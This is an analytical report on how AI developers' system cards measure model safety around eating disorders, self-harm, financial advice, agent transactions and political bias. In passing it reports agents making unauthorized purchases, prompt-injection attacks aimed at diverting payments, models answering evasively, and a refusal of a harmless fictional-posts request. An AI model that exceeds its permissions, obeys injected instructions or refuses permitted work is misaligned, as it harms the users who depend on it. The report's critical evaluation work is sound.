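These cards give no score for longer conversations about eating disorders. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 gave harmless single replies to 97.10% of risky requests on the API and 99.55% on claude.ai. For longer conversations, it gives only its experts' written observations, including that the model slightly more often introduced personal numbers, such as a body mass index or an estimate of calorie needs. Self-harm results fell so far in longer conversations that the single-reply figures are not good evidence that the model is safe to use in a diet app.

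OpenAI's August update includes a test of how models respond to users under 18 on the same subject. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm and 0.808 on eating disorders, up from 0.635 on eating disorders for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. Eating disorders had the lowest score of the six subjects in that test.

### OpenAI's October 2025 addendum

OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard tests in October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model with the October 3 update. The score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on the new mental-health test and from 0.507 to 0.976 on the emotional-reliance test. Scores on the two existing self-harm tests rose less, from 0.874 to 0.933 for messages expressing intent and from 0.805 to 0.890 for requests for instructions.

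The addendum also repeats the claim that drew the most attention, that OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts and reduced inadequate responses by 65–80%. An accompanying post, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), gives the basis for that claim and describes three ways of measuring the improvement. The table shows how much the share of inadequate responses fell under each. OpenAI reports the reductions for live traffic and clinicians directly, and those for the model grader can be calculated from the scores OpenAI published.

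| Subject | Live traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Model grader, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% | 42% |

The 65–80% figure matches the estimates for live traffic. Clinicians found smaller improvements, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, on deliberately difficult conversations. Their results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the 65–80% claim.

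OpenAI doesn't give the rates in live traffic before and after the update. A 65% reduction could take the share of inadequate responses from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI attributes the reduction for self-harm to additional safeguards as well as the improved model, so the model alone may have improved by less.

The very large gains under the model grader call for some caution, because OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses and used them both to train the model and to track its performance. The gains suggest that the training worked as OpenAI intended. They are weaker evidence that people in distress got better help, since any mistake in the guides would affect both the training and the grading.

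More than 170 experts contributed, but not all of them graded responses, and some wrote ideal answers or gave general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed just over 1,800 responses and agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. If about half the responses were undesirable, two reviewers would agree 50% of the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.42 to 0.54.

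Experts therefore disagreed on roughly one response in four. That doesn't invalidate their finding that the new model was better, since random disagreement usually makes a real improvement look smaller. But it makes a difference of two or three points between models hard to interpret, because a different group of clinicians might have applied a different standard. The agreement rates appear only in the post, so readers of the addendum alone would not see them.

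OpenAI also estimated in October that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in challenging long conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI said another update had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide and self-harm. If that means the share of safe responses grew by half, it was at most about 67% before the update, because it can't exceed 100%. The May test was probably much harder than the October one. OpenAI didn't publish the starting score or the length of the conversations, so outsiders can't reconcile the two claims.

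### When offline tests and live use disagree

Developers test models offline on prepared or simulated conversations, and online with real users, often by releasing a new model to some of them first. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card of May 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that the two kinds of test had given different results. In simulated conversations, the new model scored lower than the previous one on emotional reliance (0.963, down from 0.995) and self-harm (0.913, down from 0.924). OpenAI considered the results largely comparable and the drop in the emotional reliance score not significant. It saw no increase in undesirable responses in the online tests, and promised to "investigate the disparities" after launch.

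The simulated and online results diverged more in August. In simulated self-harm conversations, the share of bad messages tripled from 3.3% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant (a score of 0.967) to 9.9% for its replacement, GPT-5.6 Sol (0.901), and this time the change was statistically significant. OpenAI again saw no increase online, released the model and repeated its promise to investigate.

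Scores on OpenAI's ordinary self-harm test, which grades only the final reply, barely changed (0.937 and 0.934), so without the simulations, readers of the card would have had no warning.

Real users may be less adversarial than the simulated ones, in which case the weakness would rarely appear in practice. ChatGPT's additional safeguards, which OpenAI leaves out of its offline tests, may also stop some of the bad responses. Either explanation would be fairly reassuring for ordinary users of the app, but less so for a business using the API.

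The online test may also have been too small to detect the problem. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is about 500 in a million. If the old model handled 1% of those badly, there would be about five bad responses, and a doubling to ten could easily be chance. Automated systems also have to find the relevant conversations first, and OpenAI admits that these conversations are difficult to detect. Readers can't interpret "no increase" without knowing how many relevant conversations OpenAI examined and how large an increase it could have detected, and neither card includes those figures.

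Until OpenAI explains the difference, an assessor should treat the August result as evidence of a weakness under pressure, though how often it occurs in real use is unknown. Schools and counselling services have more reason to worry about this weakness than most businesses, because a larger share of their users may be in distress.

### Evidence from outside the developers

Stamatis and Hull (2026), who work outside the large developers, raise the same doubt about simulations. They argue that existing safety tests for mental-health support rely mainly on small, simulated datasets, and that nobody knows how closely the language in them resembles real use. They repeated four published tests on a leading general-purpose model and on one built for mental-health support. The tests covered suicide risk assessment, harmful content, resistance to pressure after a refusal, and jailbreaks.

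They then audited more than 20,000 real conversations with the specialised model. Such an audit can find problems that the writers of a simulation never imagined and show how often they occur. But people who choose a mental-health app may talk to it differently from people who mention their distress to ChatGPT while asking about something else, so the audit's rates can't be applied to a general chatbot. The study is also only partly independent, because its lead author works for Slingshot AI, a mental-health AI company with a commercial interest in how specialised models compare with general ones.

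The triage study by Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health as people use it and found that its crisis banner appeared inconsistently. OpenAI's and Anthropic's simulation scores would not reveal that fault, because both companies grade what the model writes and leave the banner out of the test. A hospital or school that relies on such a banner needs to test it separately, with several phrasings of the same crisis and at different points in a conversation.

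## Financial questions

System cards rarely have a separate chapter on finance, and the word can refer to four different activities: stating financial facts, advising someone on what to do with their money, helping with a fraud, and, when the model works as an agent, spending money itself. A model may do well at one of these and badly at another. For example, it might know every tax threshold and still give a retired person advice that suits a 25-year-old.

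| Activity | Example request | What recent cards offer |
|---|---|---|
| Stating facts | How much can I pay into my pension this year? | A factual test that pools finance with medicine and law |
| Giving personal advice | Should I pay off my loan or invest? | No separate score, only usage-policy rules |
| Helping with fraud | Write an invoice for work nobody did | Broader scores for illicit behaviour |
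| Making transactions | Renew our software subscription | Rates of unauthorized transactions |

Some cards also report how well a model does a financial analyst's work. This score measures capability and doesn't show whether the model is safe in any of these four activities.

### The High Stakes set

The GPT-5.5 Instant card of May 2026 reports results on High Stakes, OpenAI's set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. A language model with web access checks each response for factual errors. OpenAI reports the share of claims that contain an error and the share of responses that contain at least one. As with OpenAI's other hard sets, these figures don't measure error rates in ordinary use.

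Web access matters for financial questions because the facts change. A grader that relied on memory might accept last year's pension limit, while one that searches can find the new figure, though it can also find an outdated page or one about another country. If someone asks how much they can give their daughter tax-free without saying where they live, an answer could be right in one country and wrong in another. OpenAI doesn't report how often financial experts agreed with the grader, or whether the tested model could search the web, as ChatGPT can.

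Checking claims one by one also misses what the answer leaves out. If a person with a large credit-card debt asks about pension limits, a grader would find no errors in an answer that gives the correct limit and explains the tax relief accurately but never mentions that paying off the card would probably save more money.

### What the 52.5% claim leaves out

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), reports that the new model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, and that inaccurate claims fell by 37.3% on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

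Like the 65–80% reductions OpenAI claimed for mental health, this one means little without the starting rate. The share of wrong claims could have fallen from 10% to 4.75%, or from 2% to 0.95%. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, so readers have to look for it in the card, which shows the results only in a chart.

Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization* reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims "in internal testing" but didn't mention that the figure applied only to high-stakes prompts. A reader could easily conclude that ChatGPT now makes half as many mistakes about everything.

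Pooling the three subjects is a bigger problem for a bank or a financial adviser. The figures below are invented, with the same number of claims for each subject and an old model that got 10% of them wrong.

| Subject | Old model | New model, case A | New model, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Law | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Finance | 10% | 8.25% | 10.25% |
| All three pooled | 10% | 4.75% | 4.75% |

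OpenAI would report a 52.5% fall in both cases, even though financial errors fall by less than a fifth in case A and rise slightly in case B. If finance supplied only a tenth of the claims, the pooled figure would be even weaker evidence about financial errors. OpenAI doesn't publish each subject's share of the claims.

GPT-5.5 Instant probably makes fewer financial errors than its predecessor, since OpenAI found significant improvements on all three of its factual prompt sets. But nobody outside the company can tell from the 52.5% figure how large the financial improvement was. OpenAI could make this clear by reporting three separate results instead of one.

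### Errors per claim and errors per answer

The chance of at least one wrong claim grows with the number of claims in an answer, just as the chance of at least one bad message grows with the number of messages in a conversation. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 independent claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98^20).

The two possible starting rates for the 52.5% claim then lead to quite different results for the user.

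| Wrong claims, old and new model | 20-claim answers with an error, old model | 20-claim answers with an error, new model | Fall in flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 4.75% | 88% | 62% | 29% |
| 2% and 0.95% | 33% | 17% | 48% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that uses the wrong tax year may get every later figure in the same answer wrong. The same number of errors can therefore be spread across many answers or concentrated in a few. The per-answer rate distinguishes these cases, so it is good that OpenAI measures it, although the announcement mentions only the per-claim rate.

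Padding an answer with obvious truths lowers the error rate per claim without removing any errors. Shorter answers can make a raw count of errors look better. For example, if a model goes from 20 claims per answer with a 5% error rate to 12 claims with a 4% error rate, the average number of errors per answer falls from 1 to 0.48. That is a 52% drop, although each claim is only 20% less likely to be wrong. The card reports percentages of claims, so the 52.5% is probably a fall in the error rate, but the announcement's wording could also describe a fall in errors per answer.

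Neither measure accounts for how much an error costs. An error about a bank's founding date counts the same as an error about the penalty for an early pension withdrawal.

It's also unclear how the grader treats a mistake that the model later corrects. OpenAI illustrates GPT-5.5 Instant's improvement with an example in which it checks a user's algebra. The model first says the working is correct, then tests the solution, finds the error and solves the equation correctly. This is better than the answer from GPT-5.3 Instant, which noticed that the user's solution failed but wrongly concluded that the equation had no solution. Still, if the question were about a loan calculation, the user might stop reading after the first line and miss the correction.

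### The test in later cards

The hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card covers only conversations that users had flagged and has no High Stakes results. The corresponding section of the appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also covers only flagged conversations. The appendix on dots, the always-on agents, has no general test of factual accuracy.

This isn't enough to conclude that OpenAI has retired the set. Astra belongs to a different line of models from GPT-5.5 Instant, and OpenAI has since published several more cards and updates, including an October one for Sol and Luna. Those are the first place to look for a newer financial result.

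The results on flagged conversations can't be compared with the earlier figure either. The 37.3% in May was a fall in inaccurate claims. For Astra, OpenAI measures whether a response contains any error and whether the model repeats the particular error the user had flagged.

Flagged conversations are also likely to under-represent financial mistakes, because a user has to notice an error before flagging it. People often recognise a wrong film date at once, but someone given the wrong tax deadline may find out months later, when a penalty arrives, and never go back to the chat.

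### Financial skill and personal advice

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers finance in the chapter on capabilities. Anthropic calls finance a good subject for demonstrating what a model can do because the tasks are well defined and the outputs are verifiable. That description fits a valuation spreadsheet much better than it fits advice on whether a 58-year-old should use their savings to pay off a mortgage.

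Anthropic lists four tests, two of which measure general search skills and aren't specific to finance. Vals AI, an outside evaluation company, ran another called Finance Agent, which involves research in the filings that public companies make to the US securities regulator. Opus 4.6 had the highest score at the time, 60.7%, compared with 55.2% for Opus 4.5 and 56.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but it still failed nearly four in ten tasks.

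The fourth, Real-World Finance, is Anthropic's own set of about 50 tasks from investment banking, private equity, hedge funds and corporate finance. About 80% of them produce spreadsheets, and most of the rest produce slides. Anthropic acknowledges that no outsider has validated the test and that the model's work may need human review before anyone uses it. An investment bank could learn something from these scores, but they offer almost no evidence about advice to households, because none of the tasks requires the model to find out about a person's debts, dependants or tolerance for losses.

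System cards deal with regulated advice mainly by referring to a usage policy. Anthropic describes its policy in one sentence of the Opus 4.6 card, saying that it sets out prohibited uses and the requirements for high-risk ones. Such a policy sets rules for the customer, and might require a licensed adviser to review each recommendation before a client sees it. Citing the policy in a card shows neither what the model recommends nor whether businesses comply. People using a consumer app may have no adviser to review what the model tells them.

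A suitability test would have to vary the user's circumstances as well as the question. A tester could ask whether to invest $10,000, then repeat the question, adding that the user has a large credit-card debt, has lost a job or plans to buy a house next year. A good model would change its advice, and would ask about these circumstances if the user hadn't mentioned them. Financial planners would disagree about some cases, as physicians do in triage, so the tester would need several planners to set the standard.

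The need for such a test grew ten days after the GPT-5.5 Instant card came out, when OpenAI announced that ChatGPT users could connect their bank, credit-card and investment accounts to get budgeting advice, according to a news item carried with MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026). The connection runs through Plaid, a company that links apps to financial accounts, and supports more than 12,000 institutions. Account data could make advice more suitable, because the model no longer depends on what the user remembers to mention, but it also allows new errors, such as mistaking a transfer between two accounts for income. OpenAI doesn't describe any test with account data in the card's section on hallucinations, so the High Stakes result doesn't show how reliable this feature is.

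### Requests for help with fraud

Fraud fits the usual pattern of safety testing, in which the model should decline to help. The closest category in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant card is non-violent illicit behaviour, where the score rose from 0.927 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.957, a change that wasn't statistically significant. The category may include fraud, but the card doesn't score it separately, so good results on other offences could hide a weakness on fraud. In the overview of the Astra card, OpenAI mentions fraud as an example of the harmful agent tasks that Astra handles more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, but again gives no figure for fraud.

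A fraud score would also need a matching measure of over-refusal, because an accounts department may ask how fake-invoice schemes work so that its staff can spot them.

### Transactions made by an agent

When a model can act on websites, its financial mistakes can directly cost the user money. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for August 25, 2026 announce that ChatGPT Work can complete tasks on some websites that require sign-in, and a session may stay signed in for later tasks.

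In the Astra card, OpenAI reports how often its models made unauthorized transactions in simulated workplaces, where they used email, messaging, web browsers and sales software. OpenAI made the tasks adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase.

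| Model | Unauthorized transactions, no confirmation policy | Unauthorized transactions, with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |

Without the policy, Astra is far safer than the older models, but adding the policy nearly closes that gap. Astra then does only slightly better than the cheaper Terra. OpenAI's table omits the number of tasks and confidence intervals, so this 0.3-point difference could be due to chance.

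The right-hand column applies to users of OpenAI's own products, who get the policy by default, and the other column applies to companies that build their own agents without such instructions. Replacing Sol with Astra would make a large difference for those companies, but so would writing a good confirmation policy for Sol, since the policy cut Sol's rate by about four-fifths.

Like the results of other hard tests, these rates don't predict ordinary use. They also leave out the amounts, so a duplicate $10 subscription and a $50,000 payment to the wrong supplier would each count as one transaction. And they don't show how often the agent asks for approval it doesn't need, which matters because people who see too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

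Someone may also try to trick the agent into paying. Gray Swan, a security-testing company, and OpenAI ran a test with 1,810 prompt-injection attacks, which hide instructions in material the agent reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks aimed at data theft, data destruction and system compromise as well as unauthorized payments, so, as with High Stakes, the pooled figures don't show the risk for payments alone.

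OpenAI's test of dots more closely resembles a familiar fraud in which a fake email asks a company to redirect a payment. OpenAI gave the agent 100 simulated inboxes with 500 emails each, of which 166 were attacks. The attacks tried to divert payments, forward mail or extract private information, and none succeeded. That is encouraging, but with only 100 inboxes, the true share of inboxes with a successful attack could be about 3%. OpenAI's automated attacker wrote the attacks, and a human fraudster who knows the target company might write better ones.

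### Financial risks that general tests miss

The four activities still leave out many risks that worry regulated firms. *Mitigating AI Content Risks in Finance* (Gehrmann, 2025) lists 14 risk categories developed at Bloomberg, the financial data company where Gehrmann heads responsible AI. He contrasts them with the categories of MLCommons, an industry body, which include violent crime, hate and self-harm. The table compares some of Bloomberg's categories with OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-6 Astra.

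| Bloomberg category | What could go wrong | Nearest test in the two cards |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential disclosure | An assistant reveals an unannounced merger | Data leaks by agents, with no separate result for market-sensitive information |
| Counterfactual narrative | An answer treats a false rumour about a bank as true | General tests of factual errors |
| Impartiality | A model tells a client to buy, sell or hold a share | None reported separately |
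| Financial misconduct | A model helps manipulate a price or conceal a bribe | Broad scores for illicit behaviour |
| Jurisdiction-specific rules | An answer is lawful in one country but not in another | None reported separately |

Impartiality is the category that differs most from ordinary chatbot safety. Gehrmann's sample questions include a request for the "bull case" for Meta, the reasons its shares might rise. An analyst can properly ask for one side of an argument, but the same answer from a broker's chatbot may look to a client like a recommendation to buy. The broker also has duties of fairness that a general chatbot's developer never had to consider. A general safety score can't determine which answer is acceptable, because that depends on who deploys the model and who is asking.

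Gehrmann also reports a test of whether general-purpose safety filters catch these risks. People with backgrounds in security, engineering, finance and law attacked several financial AI applications. Their attacks yielded 10,400 inputs and 7,340 outputs, and three trained annotators labelled each item by majority vote. The researchers then ran four filters on the items: Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3, AEGIS and ShieldGemma.

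The filters had high precision but very low recall on the inputs. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the filter flags. A filter that flags 10 of 100 violations and nothing else has 100% precision but only 10% recall, so a supplier could make it look perfect by quoting only its precision. Gehrmann reports that the filters failed completely on the models' outputs. Adjusting them to catch more violations led to more false alarms on a separate set of 649 harmless business queries.

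Bloomberg sells AI tools to financial firms, so it has a commercial interest in showing that finance needs specialised safeguards. The filters were also publicly available models, not the ones OpenAI and Anthropic run on their own products. But the filters did poorly even in categories they officially supported, which is a good reason to ask a supplier for recall on financial violations specifically.

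A second experiment is relevant to any research assistant that reads filings or news before answering. The researchers put more than 5,000 harmful questions to language models, first alone and then with Wikipedia articles that a search program had retrieved. Unsafe responses from Llama 3-8B, a small open model from Meta, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Even harmless articles raised the rate, and one article was often enough to make a safe response unsafe. Gehrmann attributes this to developers doing safety training mostly on short questions without documents. The questions weren't specifically about finance, and newer models may resist the effect better, but a firm that attaches company filings to every prompt should repeat the safety tests with the filings attached.

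## Political questions

A developer can't score a model's political answers until it has decided what a fair answer is. Tests use at least four definitions. Even-handedness means responding to opposing political requests with equal depth, engagement and quality. Restraint means the model doesn't volunteer political opinions. Accuracy means the facts are right, whichever side they help. Perceived slant depends on readers, who may find an answer biased even if it meets the other three standards.

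Suppose one user asks a model for a short argument for raising the US minimum wage to $15 an hour, and another asks for a short argument against it. The model could pass some tests of how it handles these requests and fail others.

| The model's two answers | Even-handed? | No volunteered opinion? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally forceful arguments, each with an invented statistic | Yes | Yes | No |
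| Equally good and accurate arguments, plus a note telling each user that the model agrees with them | Yes | No | Yes |
| Three accurate paragraphs for the increase, three accurate bullet points against it | No | Yes | Yes |

Readers might still see a slant in answers that pass all three tests. If both arguments refer to $15 as a "living wage", a phrase that supporters of the increase tend to prefer, an opponent may feel that the answer favors the increase.

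Accuracy can also conflict with even-handedness. If one user asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and another asks for evidence that they don't, two accurate answers can't be equally strong. A developer therefore has to decide which questions are open, and it does so partly when it chooses the topics for its test of even-handedness.

### How Anthropic's paired prompts work

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the test that produces the political scores in the company's recent system cards. Anthropic had used a manual version of the test to report on political bias since February 2025. It published the automated version that November, a few months after a US executive order on ideological neutrality in the AI systems that federal agencies buy.

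The test has 150 topics and nine types of task, which gives 1,350 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of help on the same topic, but from opposing political perspectives. Some pairs ask for a persuasive essay, and others for a story, a joke or an assessment of the evidence. The variety is useful because a model might weigh evidence fairly but joke about only one party.

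A grader then applies three measures:

- Even-handedness: whether both answers are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for example with a caveat or a counterargument.
- Refusals: whether the model declines to help.

A model can't earn a good even-handedness score by refusing both sides, because the definition requires two helpful answers.

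Anthropic tested two of its own models and four from other companies.

| Model | System prompt | Even-handedness | Answers that acknowledge opposing views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | None | 97% | Below 31% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | xAI's own | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | claude.ai's | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | claude.ai's | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | None | 89% | Below 31% |
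| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Meta's own | 66% | 31% |

Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and almost never for Grok 4.

Anthropic considers the top four models similar. If the score is the share of pairs that pass, as it seems to be, Gemini failed about 40 pairs and Sonnet 4.5 about 80. But scores fluctuate between runs, and the models didn't run under the same conditions.

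The system prompt is the condition that matters most. Claude's system prompt told it to be balanced on political subjects, while GPT-5 ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the result. It reports that a later model, Sonnet 5, scores 86.2% without the claude.ai prompt and 95.7% with it. That 9.5-point gap is nearly twice the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The table therefore can't establish that Claude is more even-handed than GPT-5 when both run without instructions, or more even-handed than ChatGPT as people use it.

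The news article *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (Roytburg, 2025) lists the competitors' scores and mentions Claude's new instructions, but it doesn't mention that GPT-5 ran without a system prompt or that a Claude model did the grading.

A higher score for opposing perspectives isn't always better. A student who asks for an overview wants counterarguments, but someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not. Anthropic first reported Sonnet 4.5's score on this measure as 28% and corrected it to 35% eleven days later, which moved the model from below Grok 4 and Llama 4 to just above both.

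### What an average over 150 topics can hide

Anthropic weights every topic equally but notes that an ideal test might weight topics by how much they matter to the public. Each topic accounts for nine pairs, so a model that failed every pair on five topics and passed all the others would still score 96.7%, even if those five were abortion, immigration, guns, policing and taxes. Many users would consider such a model badly biased.

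The score also doesn't show which side a model favours. A model with 40 failed pairs might favour the left in 20 and the right in 20, or the left in all 40. It would score 97% either way, but it would have a consistent political slant only in the second case. An assessor can check for a slant by sorting the failed pairs by which side got the better answer.

The test also covers mainly current US politics and is based on a single reply to a short prompt. Models became less reliable at handling self-harm in longer conversations, and a model might similarly give a balanced first reply but drift towards the user's opinion over the next ten.

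### Whether Claude can grade Claude

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the main results, including its own answers. This is a conflict of interest, but the more serious problem is that Claude's training could skew the grades. Anthropic trains its models towards particular traits, such as answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. A grader trained this way may treat Claude's own habits, such as where it puts its caveats, as the neutral way to write, and mark down another company's model for a difference in style.

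Anthropic replies that the results don't depend strongly on the grader. It repeated the grading with other models and measured how often two graders agreed about the same pair of answers. It also measured the correlation between the overall scores they gave the tested models, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Second grader | Agreement with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness | Correlation, even-handedness | Correlation, opposing views | Correlation, refusals |
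|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94% | Above 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Anthropic adds that human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. The main results also provide some evidence that the Claude grader does not simply favour Claude models, since it ranked Gemini and Grok above both of them.

The near-perfect correlation between the two Claude graders does little to answer the objection, because they come from the same company and probably share blind spots. GPT-5 is the better check, but Anthropic appears to have calculated its 0.86 correlation from the six models' overall scores, and Llama 4 is so far behind the others that it largely determines the result. If a second grader also gave Llama 4 66% but reversed the order of the other five models, the correlation would still be about 0.90. The check therefore supports the finding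 that Llama 4 did worst, but provides almost no evidence about the order of the rest.

The agreement rates need a similar correction for chance. If two graders each pass about nine pairs in ten, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, so 92% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.56. On the same assumption, the human graders' 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.17. That figure is very rough, because Anthropic doesn't report how many pairs the human graders passed. But if it is roughly right, they barely shared a standard of even-handedness, and a model that applies one consistently is applying some particular person's or group's version of it.

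An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* shows how two graders can interpret the same instructions differently. GPT-5 graded a subsample of 250 prompts, and its grades differed most from Claude's for Llama 4. Anthropic's staff read the answers and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude marked as failing. In some of these pairs, one response only noted that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. In others, both sides got a helpful answer but one was clearly better argued.

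Claude's stricter reading is closer to Anthropic's written definition, which requires real engagement and comparable evidence. Llama 4's low score therefore partly reflects a judgement that vague answers are unfair. Someone who thinks a chatbot should stay vague about politics could accept all of Claude's observations and still reject the score.

Some of the disagreement may come from how Anthropic obtained each model's verdict. It calculates Claude's from the probabilities the model assigns to possible ratings, but for GPT-5 it had only the rating the model wrote, so it couldn't set exactly the same threshold for both.

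Anthropic's best answer to the objection is that it published the prompts and grading instructions, so a sceptic can rerun the test with a different grader or give a few hundred pairs to readers from both parties. The second check would suit one of Anthropic's goals for Claude, which is to describe each side in terms that side would recognise and support, because only people on that side can really judge whether it has.

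### Even-handedness in the 2026 cards

Anthropic still uses the same 1,350 pairs and now reports results with and without the claude.ai system prompt. Anthropic (2026) summarises its recent cards on its Transparency Hub website, which includes these results for Sonnet 5 and its September successor, Sonnet 5.5.

| Measure | Sonnet 5, API | Sonnet 5.5, API | Sonnet 5, claude.ai | Sonnet 5.5, claude.ai |
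|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | 86.2% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 99.0% |
| Acknowledges opposing views | 45.7% | 41.4% | 52.9% | 60.2% |

On the API, the number of failed pairs would have fallen from about 186 to 28. This matters most to businesses that build their own products, such as a newspaper with an election assistant, because those products don't come with the claude.ai prompt. Anthropic's standards of balance apply to its own products, and API customers may configure Claude to reflect their own values, including a political point of view, within the usage policy.

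The September card for Mythos 5.1 reports similar results. Anthropic gives a figure of 98.3% on the API, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of something. In July, Anthropic had traced most of Opus 5's gains to similar tasks, such as persuasive essays. The older Opus 4.8 more often wrote a fuller essay for one side or attached disclaimers to only one of the two essays. These faults are easy to miss in a single conversation because each user sees only one essay.

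Scores of 98% and 99% leave little room for further improvement on this test. The prompts have also been public since November 2025, so later models may have been trained on them. The improvement may still be real, but a new set of topics would test it better.

A model that treats both sides equally and almost never refuses can still avoid giving a straight answer. The paired prompts missed this weakness in Sonnet 5.5, but another of Anthropic's tests found it. The company ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Sonnet 5.5, and another model reviewed them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. Sonnet 5.5 improved on Sonnet 5 in every kind except evasiveness. It sidestepped or hedged on questions that touched on sensitive political or social subjects about as often as Sonnet 5 did, and slightly more often than most recent Claude models.

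### Election-integrity tests

Anthropic's cards also include election tests, which mainly measure whether the model will help someone interfere with an election. The basic test has 300 harmful requests, such as requests to spread false voting instructions, and 300 legitimate ones. In an April 2026 update on its election safeguards, Anthropic reported appropriate responses 100% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 99.8% for Sonnet 4.6. Later models score similarly close to 100%. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored 99.67% on the harmful requests, which is one failure in 300.

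Longer conversations are harder, as in tests on self-harm. In July, Anthropic introduced 12 scenarios in which a simulated user gradually escalates. The user might want help targeting voters by personality, writing code to clone a politician's voice, or turning an invented election claim into viral content. Anthropic runs each scenario ten times with different personas and lengths, for a total of 120 conversations.

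In that card, the models responded appropriately throughout 88% to 93% of conversations on the API and 87% to 93% on claude.ai. The system prompt made no consistent difference. Sonnet 5 scored lower with it (87%, against 91% on the API), but the margins of error are about four points.

A model that always failed one scenario and always passed the other 11 would score 92%, and so could a model that occasionally failed many of them. The first has a specific weakness that an attacker could exploit repeatedly, so an assessor should ask for the results by scenario.

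Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October, did much better. Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives its scores as 99% on the API and 98% on claude.ai, up from 93% and 87% for Haiku 4.5. It refused one of the 300 legitimate single requests. But all 12 of the longer scenarios involve potential violations, so they can't show whether Haiku 5.5 has also become less helpful to honest campaign workers in long conversations. This is a real possibility, since Opus 5 declined a user's request to write reactions to a debate from a set of fictional people, because the posts could serve as templates for a fake grassroots campaign. Anthropic counts this as good judgement, but a teacher who wanted the posts for a media literacy class might disagree.

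Besides these tests of what the model is willing to do, Anthropic tests what it could do by running a simulated influence campaign on a "helpful-only" version, which has had less safety training. One scenario asks the model to depress turnout for a candidate through fake social media accounts. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was far from able to run such an operation by itself. By September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with higher risk. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated. The finished models that Anthropic tested in July refused these tasks, so the safety of the product depends on the models continuing to refuse.

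None of the published election scores measures whether Claude gives voters correct information. For legitimate questions, Anthropic reports only how often the model refuses, so an answer that gives last year's voter registration deadline counts as a success. An assessor can check accuracy by asking about deadlines, identification rules and polling hours in several places and comparing the answers with those of the local election authority. The check is worth running with web search on and off, and again shortly before the vote, because the correct answers change.

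### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach, grading each answer by itself. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged version from each side. On immigration, they range from an angry question about "racist border militarization" to a claim that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 Thinking, the grader, looks for five faults:

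- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political stance;
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that;
- refusing without a good reason.

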